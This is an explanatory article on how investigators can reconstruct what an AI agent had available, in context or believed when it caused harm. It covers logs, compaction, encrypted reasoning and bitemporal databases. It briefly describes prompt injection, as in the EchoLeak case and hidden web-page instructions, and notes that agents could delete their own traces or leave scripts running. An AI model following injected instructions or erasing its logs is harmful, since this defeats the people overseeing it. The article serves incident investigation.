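# Reconstructing What an AI Agent Knew, and When, After an Incident

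## What does it mean to say that an AI agent knew something at a given time?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and act on the results. Agents write code, compile research, sort e-mail and make purchases. When one of them causes harm, investigators want to know what information it had at each step and whether it acted on that information. They need to know this to decide what to fix, because an agent that paid a fraudster because no warning had reached it needs a different fix from one that read the warning and paid anyway.

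People investigating human error also try to establish what someone knew at the time, and they can usually ask that person. Investigators can question an agent too, but what it recalls afterwards is weak evidence of the information it was using at the time. They therefore rely on records, and which records they need depends on what they mean by "knew".

### How an agent runs

A language model keeps nothing between calls except what it learned in training, so the software around it has to supply everything else each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request, and sends them to the model. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it outputs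 a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the result to the end of the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model writes its final message.

Anthropic's models work the same way. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer normally sends the full conversation with every request, and can write the model's earlier replies instead of using real ones. An option still in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a short while. So the model's "memory" of what it did a minute ago is whatever text the software gives it now.

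A model's context is all the text it receives in one call, and a run's transcript is the stored sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. The two are nearly the same for a short run, but they differ on long runs because a model can take in only so much text at once. To stay within that limit, the software may delete old tool results. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears them before the prompt reaches the model. The software may also use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a shorter summary. Codex does this automatically past a certain length, and part of the replacement is an encrypted item that anyone reading the files later can't read. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later".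 A transcript may therefore contain a sentence that was no longer in the model's context when it acted.

The transcript may also hold some of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. How much depends on the company that runs the model. Codex, for instance, receives a readable summary and an encrypted version of the reasoning.

### Three senses of "knew"

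Suppose a company's agent pays invoices. In the morning, a supplier emails to warn that someone is sending false invoices in its name, with a new bank account on them. In the afternoon, the agent pays one of the false invoices. Did it know the invoice was false?

In the weakest sense, the agent knew about the warning if it was available, meaning stored somewhere the agent could reach. An investigator can establish this from the mail server's delivery record and the agent's access rights. In a stronger sense, the agent knew if the warning was in context, meaning part of the text the model received in the call where it ordered the payment. To establish this, an investigator needs the tool call that opened the message, the result that came back, and some assurance that nothing removed the text before the payment call. In the strongest sense, the agent knew if the model believed the warning.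 The evidence for this is indirect and comes from the chain of thought, if there is one, and what the agent did next.

| What happened to the e-mail | In what sense the agent knew | Main evidence | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrived after the payment, or in a mailbox closed to the agent | None | Delivery record, access rights | Missing data |
| It arrived and the agent never opened it | Available | Delivery record, no tool call that opened it | Poor retrieval |
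| The agent opened it and dismissed it as a hoax | Available, in context | Context of the payment call, chain of thought | Poor judgement |
| The agent opened it, accepted it and paid anyway | All three | As above, plus signs that the model accepted the warning | Failure to apply what it knew |

Some cases do not fit the table neatly. If the agent listed its inbox, the sender and subject line were in context but the body of the message was not, so the test must be applied to particular pieces of text rather than to the e-mail as a whole. Blame for poor retrieval can also depend on the agent's design. *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents' memory systems, classes retrieval failures as separate from reasoning failures because a model cannot use a memory that the retriever never supplies. That is fair when a separate component does the retrieving, but many agents now load information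 "just in time", as Anthropic puts it, choosing for themselves which files or messages to open. An agent that sees the subject line "Fraud warning" and does not open the message has made a bad choice. A model can also believe things that were neither on file nor in context, because it learned them in training or made them up.

Some writers conflate these senses. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) defines what an agent believed at the time of a decision as the set of facts its database held at that time, and calls that set "exactly reconstructible". With the right kind of database, the set can be recovered, and it is worth having. But it records only what was available to the agent, so this definition would count the agent as believing even the unopened e-mails in its mailbox. Belief is much harder to establish. After a 2026 test in which an agent attacked a real software project,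 the UK AI Security Institute remained unsure when the agent had understood that its targets were real.

How often each fault is to blame varies so much with the task that no general rate seems usable. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted failures in how groups of agents used evidence. It applied 780 labels for evidence that the agents never retrieved or matched to the wrong question, 300 for evidence that they ignored or did not pass on, and 14 for evidence that they misread. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), an audit of 100 failed episodes, found more failures to act on evidence than failures to obtain it. In 21 episodes, a check that the agent itself had run printed the violation, but the agent made no correction in any of its four submissions. In only 5 episodes, the agent never ran the test that would have exposed the problem.

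A failure classification is much more useful to an investigation if it separates information the agent never had from information it had but overlooked. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) does this, labelling the first "insufficient context" and the second "context miss". *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, does not. Its largest class of failure, which covers 30.2% of cases, combines facts the agent never retrieved with facts it read but did not combine or retain, so an investigator cannot use that class to tell whether the agent ever had a fact.

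*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on the gap between having a fact and using it. The researchers gave 16 systems conversations that revealed 1,000 facts and preferences of invented users, then tested each fact twice in separate sessions. In one session they asked for the fact directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). In the other they set a task where the fact should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on about two-thirds of the facts it could recall. GPT-4o-mini, given the whole conversation history, acted on 16.3%. Neither is a current model, and newer ones may well do better.

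Feng and colleagues then took the 722 cases in which one memory system, Mem0 running on GPT-4o-mini, had recalled the fact but failed to act on it. They reran the task with the original conversation in the context. If that fixed the failure, they attributed it to retrieval (30.7% of cases). If it did not, they added a plain statement of the fact, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". Where that worked, the model had failed to extract the fact from the conversation (53.0%). In the remaining 16.2%, the model ignored the fact even when it was stated plainly.

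The retrieval share is an inference from the reruns, since the agent might also start using a conversation that Mem0 had originally fetched among many others once it was given that conversation alone. Still, the agent answered a direct question correctly in all 722 cases, and in roughly a third of them the fact was probably not in context when it did the task. An investigator who questions an agent after an incident and gets the right answer has therefore shown little more than that the fact was available.

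### Actual knowledge and reason to know

Unopened letters are an old problem in commercial law. The Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have enacted in nearly identical form, addresses it by distinguishing knowledge from notice. In West Virginia Legislature's *§46-1-202. Notice; knowledge*, "knowledge" means actual knowledge. A person has "notice" of a fact if they actually know it, have received a notification of it, or have reason to know it from other facts they know. Due delivery to the right place of business counts as receipt. Under these definitions, the supplier's unopened warning could give notice without giving knowledge.

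Under the Code's text in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2007 Minnesota Statutes* (2007), an organisation exercises due diligence if it maintains reasonable routines for getting significant information to the person conducting the transaction. If an AI agent conducts the transaction instead, poor retrieval raises the question of whether the company's routines were reasonable. However, "should have known" only loosely matches "available", because it depends on how much looking is reasonable as well as on what the agent could access. For example, nobody would expect an agent with access to a mailbox of a hundred thousand messages to have read every one.

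The law also ascribes knowledge to people and organisations, and courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered disputed cryptocurrency trades made by a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) reports that the majority asked what the programmer actually knew or should have known when he wrote the program. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* adds that the relevant period lasted until the parties formed the contract. The programmer's e-mail the next morning about a "major" database breakdown therefore did not help, since it showed his state of mind only after he had learned of the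 trades.

That strictness about dates also suits agents, whose explanations after the event have the same defect. Looking to the programmer is a poor fit, however, because nobody wrote a rule that made the invoice agent pay. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) also points out that an agent given the same inputs twice need not behave the same way.

### Sorting the causes

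Establishing the sense in which the agent knew something narrows down the fault but doesn't explain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a scheme for explaining such faults, in the tradition of accident analysis in fields such as aviation. The scheme distinguishes three kinds of cause, which usually act together.

System factors stay the same from one use of an agent to the next. They are the training data and feedback, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model and its tools. Contextual factors are specific to one use, and include an unclear task, a tool that fails, and missing, wrong or malicious information. Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, in which the agent fails to notice an input, misunderstands it, chooses badly, or carries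 out its choice badly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for visible flaws in output and behaviour, and say that it implies no human-like mental state, so an investigator can use the label without deciding whether models have beliefs.

In the invoice agent's case, a warning that never arrived is a contextual factor. If the warning arrived but stayed unopened, the cause could be a system factor, such as a search tool that returned only the ten newest messages, or a failure to notice. If the agent dismissed the warning, it made an error of understanding or of decision.

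Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of information to test such hypotheses. The first is activity logs, which should record the inputs and outputs of every component, including the scaffolding, along with the model's reasoning and timestamps. The second is system documentation and access, which covers the exact model version, a log of changes, settings such as random seeds and, for serious incidents, access to the model itself so that investigators can try to re-create the event. The third is information about tools, including what each tool could do, what it returned, what errors occurred and its state before and after.

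They also chart which items bear on which causes, but they seem wrong to treat external information, such as the text of a web page, as evidence of contextual factors only. To establish that an agent failed to notice something, the investigator must show that the thing was there to notice, which requires the external text.

A case study by Ezell and colleagues shows the difficulty with belief. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an e-mail with hidden instructions. Although the e-mail was in Copilot's context, the researchers could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a genuine request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Microsoft's engineers would want to know which it was, since the two failures presumably need different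 remedies.

### Incidents as trajectories

Ezell and colleagues' scheme includes little about the order of events. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026), which draws on 23 experts, makes order central. It proposes that a report on a security incident should describe a trajectory, the whole sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and effects on the surroundings that led to the harmful state. A single input and its output may be enough to explain what went wrong with an ordinary AI system, but they are seldom enough with an agent.

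Whether an agent knew something depends on which step is in question, because the model's context changes with every call. Suppose the invoice agent opened the warning e-mail at step 12, the software compacted the conversation at step 40 and left the warning out of the summary, and the agent paid at step 55. The agent had read the warning, but the model's context no longer contained any trace of it when the agent paid. An investigator who looked only at the final call would blame missing data, and one who knew only that the agent had opened the e-mail would blame its judgement. Both would miss the actual fault, which was in the compaction.

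Pustozerova and colleagues want operators to store the full context along the trajectory in a tamper-proof form, because manipulated text may exist only briefly and leave no trace. Gruber and Hilgert, who examined the traces that the personal assistant OpenClaw leaves on disk, treat "knowledge reconstruction" as a separate phase of an investigation. They aim only to approximate what the agent knew, because OpenClaw does not keep the context it actually sent to the model.

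The trajectory paper also recommends giving investigators three kinds of record that Ezell and colleagues do not ask for. The first is a record of every read from and write to the agent's memory, which can reveal a false "fact" that an attacker planted long before it did any harm. The second is the chain of delegation, which shows who or what set each task and where one component trusted another. The third, where several agents work together, is the messages between them. One agent may open the supplier's warning while another, with its own context, makes the payment. Unless the first agent passes the warning on, the second never has it in context, even if the system as a whole appears well informed.

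## What records does an agent's run leave, and what do they omit?

When the invoice agent pays the fraudster, the payment leaves records in at least four places. Different organisations hold these records and keep most of them for debugging, billing or security rather than for investigations.

| Log | Who holds it | What it contains | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software's own trace | The operator, or the user whose machine the agent runs on | Messages, tool calls and results, timings, sometimes a summary of the reasoning | Whatever the operator sets, often weeks |
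| Model provider's request log | The company that runs the model | The request as it arrived, the output, the account, the time | Days or weeks, or no time at all under some contracts |
| Log of the tool or service | The bank, mail host, database or code host | The account used, the operation, the time, the outcome | Months, and years for payments |
| Network and machine logs | The operator's IT staff or cloud host | Connections, programs started, files opened or changed | Days to months |

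The periods are rough, because settings and contracts vary a great deal.

Most investigations start with the agent software's trace, since no other log links the model's text to the action. The trace is also easy to lose, because coding agents often write it to the user's disk, where an agent with enough access could alter or delete it.

The provider's log can be closer to what the model received, because some providers edit the context on their own servers after the operator sends it. But the operator usually has to ask for the log, and has to do so quickly. The company may not discover the fraud until the real supplier asks where its money is, and by then the provider may have deleted the record.

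The bank's log is good evidence of what happened, as opposed to what the model wrote about it, but poor evidence of who did it. If the agent uses an employee's login, the log lists the employee. Similarly, the mail server's log can show that some program fetched the warning, but not that the text reached the model. Logs can also be incomplete, so a missing entry is weak evidence that an agent never opened a file. In 2025, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot caused the audit log to omit some of the files Copilot had read.

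Network and machine logs contain little text, because encryption hides what passes over a connection. They are mainly useful for checking the other logs. They can reveal a wrong clock, or a script the agent started that kept running after the agent's trace ended.

### What it takes to rebuild one call

To establish what was in context when the agent ordered the payment, an investigator needs the exact text of that model call, or its tokens (the short chunks into which a model's software splits text). If the operator saved the whole request, little work remains. Often the operator saved only the parts, and then the log has to identify the right version of each one: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions, the earlier messages, the tool results and any passages that a search retrieved. The log should also record which version of the search index the passages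 came from.

To interpret the text, investigators also need information that is not in it: the exact model version, the sampling settings (which control how randomly the model picks each token), the identity under which the agent acted, and any approval a person gave.

Even a perfect copy of the request can differ slightly from what the model read. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation on how Claude models reason before answering, the company's servers add the reasoning settings to the prompt. These include the effort level, which governs how much work the model puts into a response. Anthropic is also phasing sampling settings out of its interface. Since the version dated 21 October 2026, the interface has rejected any request that sets the three usual ones. For a log of calls to Claude, the interface version and effort level are therefore more important to record than the temperature,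 which older checklists include.

### What the standards record

Two published designs show how much of this list operators are likely to have. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software keeps of its own operation. The April 2026 text of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies what to record about each model call, search and tool call. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes a log that covers a model from training to daily use and records who approved each change.

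| Item | Telemetry convention | Audit-trail design |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Optional | A digest and a redacted summary, with a pointer to a fuller log |
| Model version | By default | Yes, linked to its approval |
| System prompt | Optional | Version, at each change |
| Tool definitions | Optional, and discouraged as a default | Version, at each change |
| Sampling settings | By default | At each change |
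| Retrieved passages | Optional, and the minimum is an ID and a score | Left to the fuller log |
| Index version | No field | Yes |
| Tool arguments and results | Optional | Left to the fuller log |
| Identity | Conversation ID, where there is one | The person or system responsible for each event |
| Approvals | No field | Yes, with reasons and conditions |

If the invoice agent's operator had installed OpenTelemetry with its default settings, the trace would show that a named model received 48,000 tokens and returned 300, that the agent called a tool for reading e-mail at 14:02 and a payment tool at 14:05, and that neither call failed. It would not show which e-mail the agent read, what the e-mail said, or which account the agent paid. The bank could supply the account number, but nobody could reconstruct the model's context from this trace.

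OpenTelemetry tells toolmakers to leave out instructions and messages unless the user opts in, because it considers them sensitive and often large. Implementations follow this. According to Greptime (2026), a database company's guide to the conventions, the library for OpenAI's models captures prompts only if the developer turns that on.

Opting in does not guarantee a full copy either. The conventions let toolmakers offer ways to filter or shorten messages, and let an operator's own code modify them before the software records them. An investigator who finds a short message in a trace should therefore ask for the logging configuration before concluding that the model received it in that form. For live systems with sensitive data or high volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the trace. The upload code should run even for calls whose traces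 the system discards, which matters because busy systems often keep only a fraction of their traces. The April text of the conventions has yet to define the format of the references.

The conventions are also still changing. They have moved to a separate repository, according to *Moved*, OpenTelemetry's notice on the old page. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* dates the move to June 2026, with version 1.42.0 of the core conventions. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found that the new repository had no official release by 21 August and still marked the conventions as "Development". Software built on version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep emitting its old format by default. Two agents in one company may therefore record the same event differently, so it helps to log the version of the conventions too.

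Ojewale and colleagues address a different problem, that organisations often can't say which version of a system was live or who had approved it. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the facts about its version, settings and approvals are scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and e-mail threads. Their design would gather these into one ordered log. The log would also record waivers of normal controls and formal statements, such as a statement that a dataset's licence permits its use. Each entry for an approval or waiver would include the person responsible, the reason, and any limits, such as the user groups it covers.

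This is very useful for deciding whether the invoice agent should have been able to pay anyone at all, but less useful for deciding what it knew at 14:05. Ojewale and colleagues concede that the bank would still have to analyse its other logs and interview staff to learn why that customer got bad advice. For individual calls, their demonstration software stores a digest of the request and of the response, the time taken, and an optional short preview. A digest is a short fingerprint of a text. It can confirm that a later copy is the right one, but nobody can recover the text from it. Their example approvals cover datasets, model versions and rollouts rather than single actions, so an operator would have to add an event to record a manager's click approving a payment.

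Their recommendation that the log record what the operator was logging at the time, and how long it meant to keep those records, deserves wider use. Without this information, an investigator cannot tell whether a missing event never happened or just wasn't recorded.

### Text that dropped out of the context

A log can also mislead by containing more than the model received. The software around the model may shorten a long tool result before passing it to the model. Ezell and colleagues mention that a coding agent might fail to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal. The terminal's log would contain every message, and an investigator who relied on it would blame the model for ignoring an error it never received.

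Context editing, Anthropic's setting for clearing old tool results, creates the same problem on a larger scale. Once a developer turns it on, by default it starts clearing when the prompt passes 100,000 tokens and keeps only the three most recent results. Anthropic's servers replace each cleared result with a placeholder, but the operator's own copy of the conversation still contains the full results.

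According to Anthropic's documentation, the full response includes a count of the tool results that the server cleared for that call. The server clears the oldest results first, so if the operator saved the whole response and not just the model's words, an investigator can usually work out from the count and the settings which results were gone.

Compaction is harder to undo, and how hard depends on the provider. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a readable summary. By default, the model writes it when the conversation reaches 150,000 tokens, and on later calls the server drops everything before it. An investigator can check whether the summary includes the warning. It may well not, because the default instructions are to include whatever would help the model continue the task, and a warning about a supplier may not seem useful before that supplier's invoice comes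 up.

Anthropic's software kit can also compact a conversation on the operator's machine, which replaces the program's own history with a summary. If a tool call is still awaiting its result then, the kit removes the call before the model writes the summary, so the surviving conversation can lack a call that the model made.

OpenAI's servers instead return an encrypted item, as in Codex. OpenAI's reference pages give an example response in which the user's message appears in plain text, followed by the encrypted item. According to earlier documentation quoted in a forum post, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's messages are kept word for word, and the encrypted item replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The supplier's warning reached the agent as a tool result, so after compaction it would be either inside the encrypted item or gone,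 and an investigator reading the files could not tell which. The encrypted item can also contain definitions of tools that the developer added during the run.

OpenAI also tells developers that they may drop everything before the latest compaction item to make requests smaller and faster. The agent can continue without the older messages, but a developer who keeps no other copy loses the evidence of what the agent read.

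### Sources that have changed since

Sometimes the log records where the agent looked but not what it found there. Investigators can then recover what it found only if the source has stayed the same, and three common sources change over time.

One is the agent's own memory. Many agents keep notes in files that they reread later, and when context editing and Anthropic's memory tool are both on, the model gets a warning to save anything important before the server clears old results. A note may therefore be the only way the supplier's warning could reach the payment call. Suppose the agent pays on Monday, learns of the fraud on Tuesday and rewrites its note to say that the new bank account is fraudulent. An investigator who opens the file on Wednesday would think the agent knew about the fraud when it paid. Keeping every version of the file prevents this mistake, and so does the record of memory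 reads and writes that Pustozerova and colleagues recommend, if it includes the contents. TrueFoundry, the software company that published Wang's post, says the current OpenTelemetry conventions define memory operations, so a standard way to log them is at least being developed.

A record of a document search may not be enough to reconstruct what the model received. A company's search tool works from an index, a processed copy of its documents, which engineers rebuild when the documents or the search method change. An OpenTelemetry record of a search, if the operator turned it on, need only contain an ID and a relevance score for each document. After a rebuild, the same ID may lead to a different text, and the same query may return a different ranking. Saving the retrieved passages shows what the model received, but the investigator also needs the old index to find out why the model did not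 receive a relevant warning. The warning may have ranked eleventh when the tool returned ten results, or the index may not yet have contained it, and these two faults need different fixes.

Web pages are the hardest of the three to reconstruct because the operator does not control them. An attacker can hide instructions for agents in a page and remove them an hour later, and a site can serve different text to an agent than to a person using a browser. A logged address therefore proves very little about what the agent read. Only a record of the text returned to the agent can establish that, and the OpenTelemetry conventions make recording tool results optional.

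### Reasoning that the operator cannot read

Operators of Claude models now get less of the chain of thought than they used to. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. The newest Claude models return no readable reasoning by default. Operators can request the summary, but no setting returns the original. Anthropic says this is to prevent misuse.

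A summary is still useful, but a different model writes it, so an investigator should not rely on its exact wording. If the summary calls an invoice "suspicious", the original may have used a weaker word. Some models also write short progress notes for the user between tool calls. When summaries are on, these notes look the same as summaries of reasoning, so an investigator could easily mistake what the model told the user for its private reasoning.

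The operator receives the full reasoning only in encrypted form, in a field called the signature. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes finding a signature with no text in the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had written to his disk. The signature is still worth keeping, because when the operator sends it back with the next request, Anthropic's servers decrypt it and put the original reasoning back into the context. Anthropic could therefore presumably recover the reasoning for an investigation even after deleting its own copy, if it still had the key and was willing. Signatures from several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so an outside investigator cannot get around Anthropic by sending them from an unlinked account.

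An older model's transcript can also include more than the model had in context, because Anthropic's servers strip out the reasoning from earlier turns before the input reaches the model. Newer models keep that reasoning by default.

Better telemetry cannot fix any of this, because only the provider can expose the model's private reasoning. As TrueFoundry notes, the OpenTelemetry conventions can make it possible to reconstruct an agent's path through a task, but they do not expose that reasoning.

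### Records that sit elsewhere, or nowhere

Many agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which often keep their own logs. If a sub-agent reads a supplier's warning and reports "nothing urgent", the main agent's transcript contains only the mailbox check and that reply, and an investigator who reads only the transcript would conclude that no warning had arrived. To find the sub-agent's log and match it to the right point in the transcript, the investigator needs an identifier that both share, but OpenTelemetry requires a conversation identifier only when the software has one available.

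A zero-retention contract removes the provider's copy. Under one, Anthropic does not store data from compaction after returning the response, and OpenAI says its own compaction is compatible with zero retention if the developer also turns storage off. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want such a contract. But it leaves only the operator's copy, and an operator who also keeps OpenTelemetry's default settings may not have one. The investigator would then have only the logs of the bank and the mail server, which cannot show what was in the agent's context.

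### The case against keeping everything

An operator could address these gaps by saving every request in full, but this takes a lot of storage because the software normally resends the whole conversation with every call. If each of *n* calls adds *s* tokens to the conversation, the full requests add up to *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. A run of 100 calls that each add 1,000 tokens produces a conversation of 100,000 tokens, but about 5 million tokens of requests. Almost all of that is repetition, so the operator can instead store each message once and keep, for every call, a list of the messages it contained and any edits. In this example, that preserves the same information at roughly a fiftieth of the size, so storage cost seems a weak reason for keeping nothing. Ojewale and colleagues worry more about the labour of reading such logs, since a busy system can generate millions of records, and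 they want tools that summarise the records and flag anomalies.

Privacy is a stronger objection. An agent that reads a mailbox copies other people's letters into its context, and a full log copies them again into a system that many engineers may be able to open. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs favour metadata over raw text, and they warn against using logs as an excuse to watch workers or users. Agents also handle passwords and access keys, which appear in tool arguments and results, so anyone who steals the log may get those too.

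The usual solution is to remove sensitive data before storing the records. This works well for passwords, because an investigator hardly ever needs to know them. It works less well for other data, such as bank account numbers, because the account number is what distinguishes the false invoice from a real one. It is better to replace each number with a consistent code, so that an investigator can see that the account on the invoice differs from the one on file without learning either number.

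For the rest, the best reply is to keep the full text but restrict who can read it. The operator can encrypt it and store it separately, with stricter access than everyday telemetry, as OpenTelemetry and Ojewale and colleagues both suggest in outline. It can also log every time someone opens the text. Keeping a record also doesn't require publishing it. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and so usually lack sensitive material such as the chain of thought. Their proposal distinguishes what an incident report should include from what companies should retain and give to investigators on request.

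Access controls do not remove the risk of a breach, and some text is too sensitive to keep for long, so how long operators keep logs should depend on what the agent can do. Logs from an agent that drafts birthday messages hardly need to be kept for more than a week. If an agent moves money or changes live software, operators should keep its full contexts for at least as long as the harm might take to surface, which is probably several months for a false invoice, and longer where the law requires it. Operators also need a way to suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident, and to ask the provider to do the same, because the provider's copy is likely to expire first.

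## How can a database show what was on file when the agent acted?

A log of an agent's run can show what the agent read, but not whether the company had better information on file. To check that, an investigator needs the company's records as they stood at the time, which an ordinary database does not keep. For example, when a clerk changes a supplier's bank account number, the new number overwrites the old one, so nobody can later tell from the entry which number an agent would have found.

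A bitemporal database keeps old versions of a fact and stores two periods with each version. Valid time is the period during which the fact holds in the world. Transaction time, also called system time, is the period during which the database held that version. The two differ whenever someone records a change late or in advance, which happens often in most companies.

### Two kinds of time

*A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) gave the distinction its present form. Earlier researchers had used various names, including "physical" and "logical" time, and disagreed about the details. The paper's example is a university's staff list. Merrie became a full professor on 1 December 1982, but the university recorded the promotion only on 15 December. Tom joined the faculty on 5 December. A query for Merrie's rank when Tom arrived returns "associate" from the database as of 10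 December and "full" from the database as of 20 December.

A database needs both valid time and transaction time to show what was true on a given date and what was on file then. If it kept only transaction time, it could restore any past state of the list, but it could not record that the promotion took effect two weeks before anyone entered it. If it kept only valid time, the university could correct the promotion date, but the correction would erase all evidence that the list had been wrong for two weeks, which an investigator looking into an agent's mistake needs.

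Snodgrass and Ahn also set different rules for changing valid times and transaction times. People may revise valid times, because they often find out later that they had the history wrong. The database sets transaction times itself, and a stored state does not change.

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, traces the idea from there, through later work by Snodgrass and Christian Jensen on managing such data, to SQL:2011. This version of the standard database language added "system-versioned" tables, which keep transaction time, and "application-time period" tables, which keep valid time. jOOQ's *Temporal tables*, a page in a programming library's manual, names DB2, MariaDB, Oracle and SQL Server as products that implement one kind or both. SAP's HANA database also follows the standard. According to SAP's *Working with Temporal Tables*, a system-versioned table gains a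 new version of the record at every change, and nobody may alter the recorded periods afterwards. (Whether an administrator could get round such a ban is a question about tampering.)

Niksarli and Baheti (2026), in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, call these features underused in most application databases. An investigator should ask early whether versioning was already on for the tables the agent read, since switching it on after the incident does not bring back the old rows.

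### A payment to an old account

Each row in a bitemporal table holds a fact and two intervals. An interval includes its start and excludes its end, and an open end means "until further notice". A correction adds new rows without overwriting the old ones. The database changes only the end of an old row's transaction time, which it sets to the moment of the correction.

Suppose a supplier uses account 111 and moves to account 222 from 1 March. A clerk records the change only on 4 March at 10:00. The table then looks like this:

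| Row | Account | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 10 January | Open | 10 January, 09:00 | 4 March, 10:00 |
| 2 | 111 | 10 January | 1 March | 4 March, 10:00 | Open |
| 3 | 222 | 1 March | Open | 4 March, 10:00 | Open |

Row 1 is what the database held until the clerk's correction. Rows 2 and 3 together are what it has held since. To ask which account was valid at time *v*, as recorded at time *t*, the investigator selects the rows for which

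*valid from* ≤ *v* < *valid until* and *recorded from* ≤ *t* < *recorded until*.

XTDB, an open-source bitemporal database, has a short way to write this. Adapted from the examples in XTDB's *Durable execution needs a time machine*, the query for 3 March at 15:00 would be:

```
SELECT account
FROM suppliers
  FOR VALID_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-03-03T15:00:00Z'
  FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-03-03T15:00:00Z'
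WHERE _id = 'SUPPLIER-17'
```

At that moment, an agent pays the supplier's invoice to account 111. The query matches row 1 and returns 111, so the agent paid the account that was on file. If the investigator leaves out the system-time line, the query uses what the company knows today, matches row 3 and returns 222. An investigator who ran only that version would blame the agent for ignoring the supplier's new details, when the company had not yet recorded them. An investigator who looks up the supplier in an ordinary database makes the same mistake, because it contains only what the company knows today.

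Running both versions is useful because the difference between them is also a finding. Here it shows that the fault lay in the three days it took to record the change. The next step is to find out when the supplier's notice arrived.

The next day, 4 March, the agent pays a second invoice at 10:05 and again uses account 111. It had read that number in the supplier's entry at 09:58, then spent seven minutes matching the invoice to a purchase order. The entry was corrected two minutes after the agent read it, so the as-recorded query for 10:05 returns 222 and could wrongly suggest that the agent made a mistake. The same query for 09:58 returns 111. The remedy is probably to make the software fetch the account again just before it pays.

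The investigator can conclude this only if something logged the read time, which is when the agent fetched the fact into its context. Without the read time, this case looks the same as one in which the agent read "222" at 10:03 and paid 111 anyway, perhaps because an old note in its memory listed 111.

### What a read log adds

A bitemporal database keeps a history of changes to its data, so it can establish what was available to the agent. Establishing what was in the agent's context requires a read log, because the database doesn't record who read the data.

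Each record needs to be queried as of the time the agent read it. Using one time for the whole run does little harm when the run lasts a second, but an agent may work for hours and read hundreds of records. Advice on the subject often uses one time anyway. *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks*, a blog post that makes a good case for bitemporal memory, describes an agent that wrongly approves a refund at 14:32, and proposes querying the memory store as of 14:32 to find out what the agent believed. The result would include facts the agent never retrieved, as well as any correction that arrived between the agent's read and 14:32. XTDB likewise suggests querying the data as of the time the run executed.

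A useful read log entry would identify the run, the tool call, the record, the version returned, and the time. If the log includes the version, the investigator can find the right row without comparing clocks, but must still check whether the text was still in the agent's context when it paid.

*MemoSync* (2026), a tool that lets programmers manage a coding agent's memory, does more than log reads. It records which memory items the software put into the agent's context, and after each turn a separate branch of the conversation reviews what the agent did with each one. The review labels each item as violated, as having shaped the agent's actions, as not called for in that turn, or as having no visible effect. In one example, the agent records a charge as 12.5 despite a memory item on how to enter amounts. The review flags the violation, the user makes the item mandatory, and on the next run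 the agent records 1250 cents.

For an investigator, the list of items in context is more reliable evidence than the verdicts. The verdicts are one model's opinion of another model's conduct, and "shaped" is a causal claim that the transcript can't fully support. *MemoSync* does label which verdicts come from the audit and which rest on the agent's own citations.

### Agent memories that keep both times

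The supplier's account sits in a company database, but agents also act on facts in their own memory, and many memory systems overwrite old entries. According to *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks*, Mem0 uses a language model to compare each new fact with similar old ones and decide whether to add, update or delete. A trace may then show that the agent read a certain memory item, but nobody can tell what the item contained that day.

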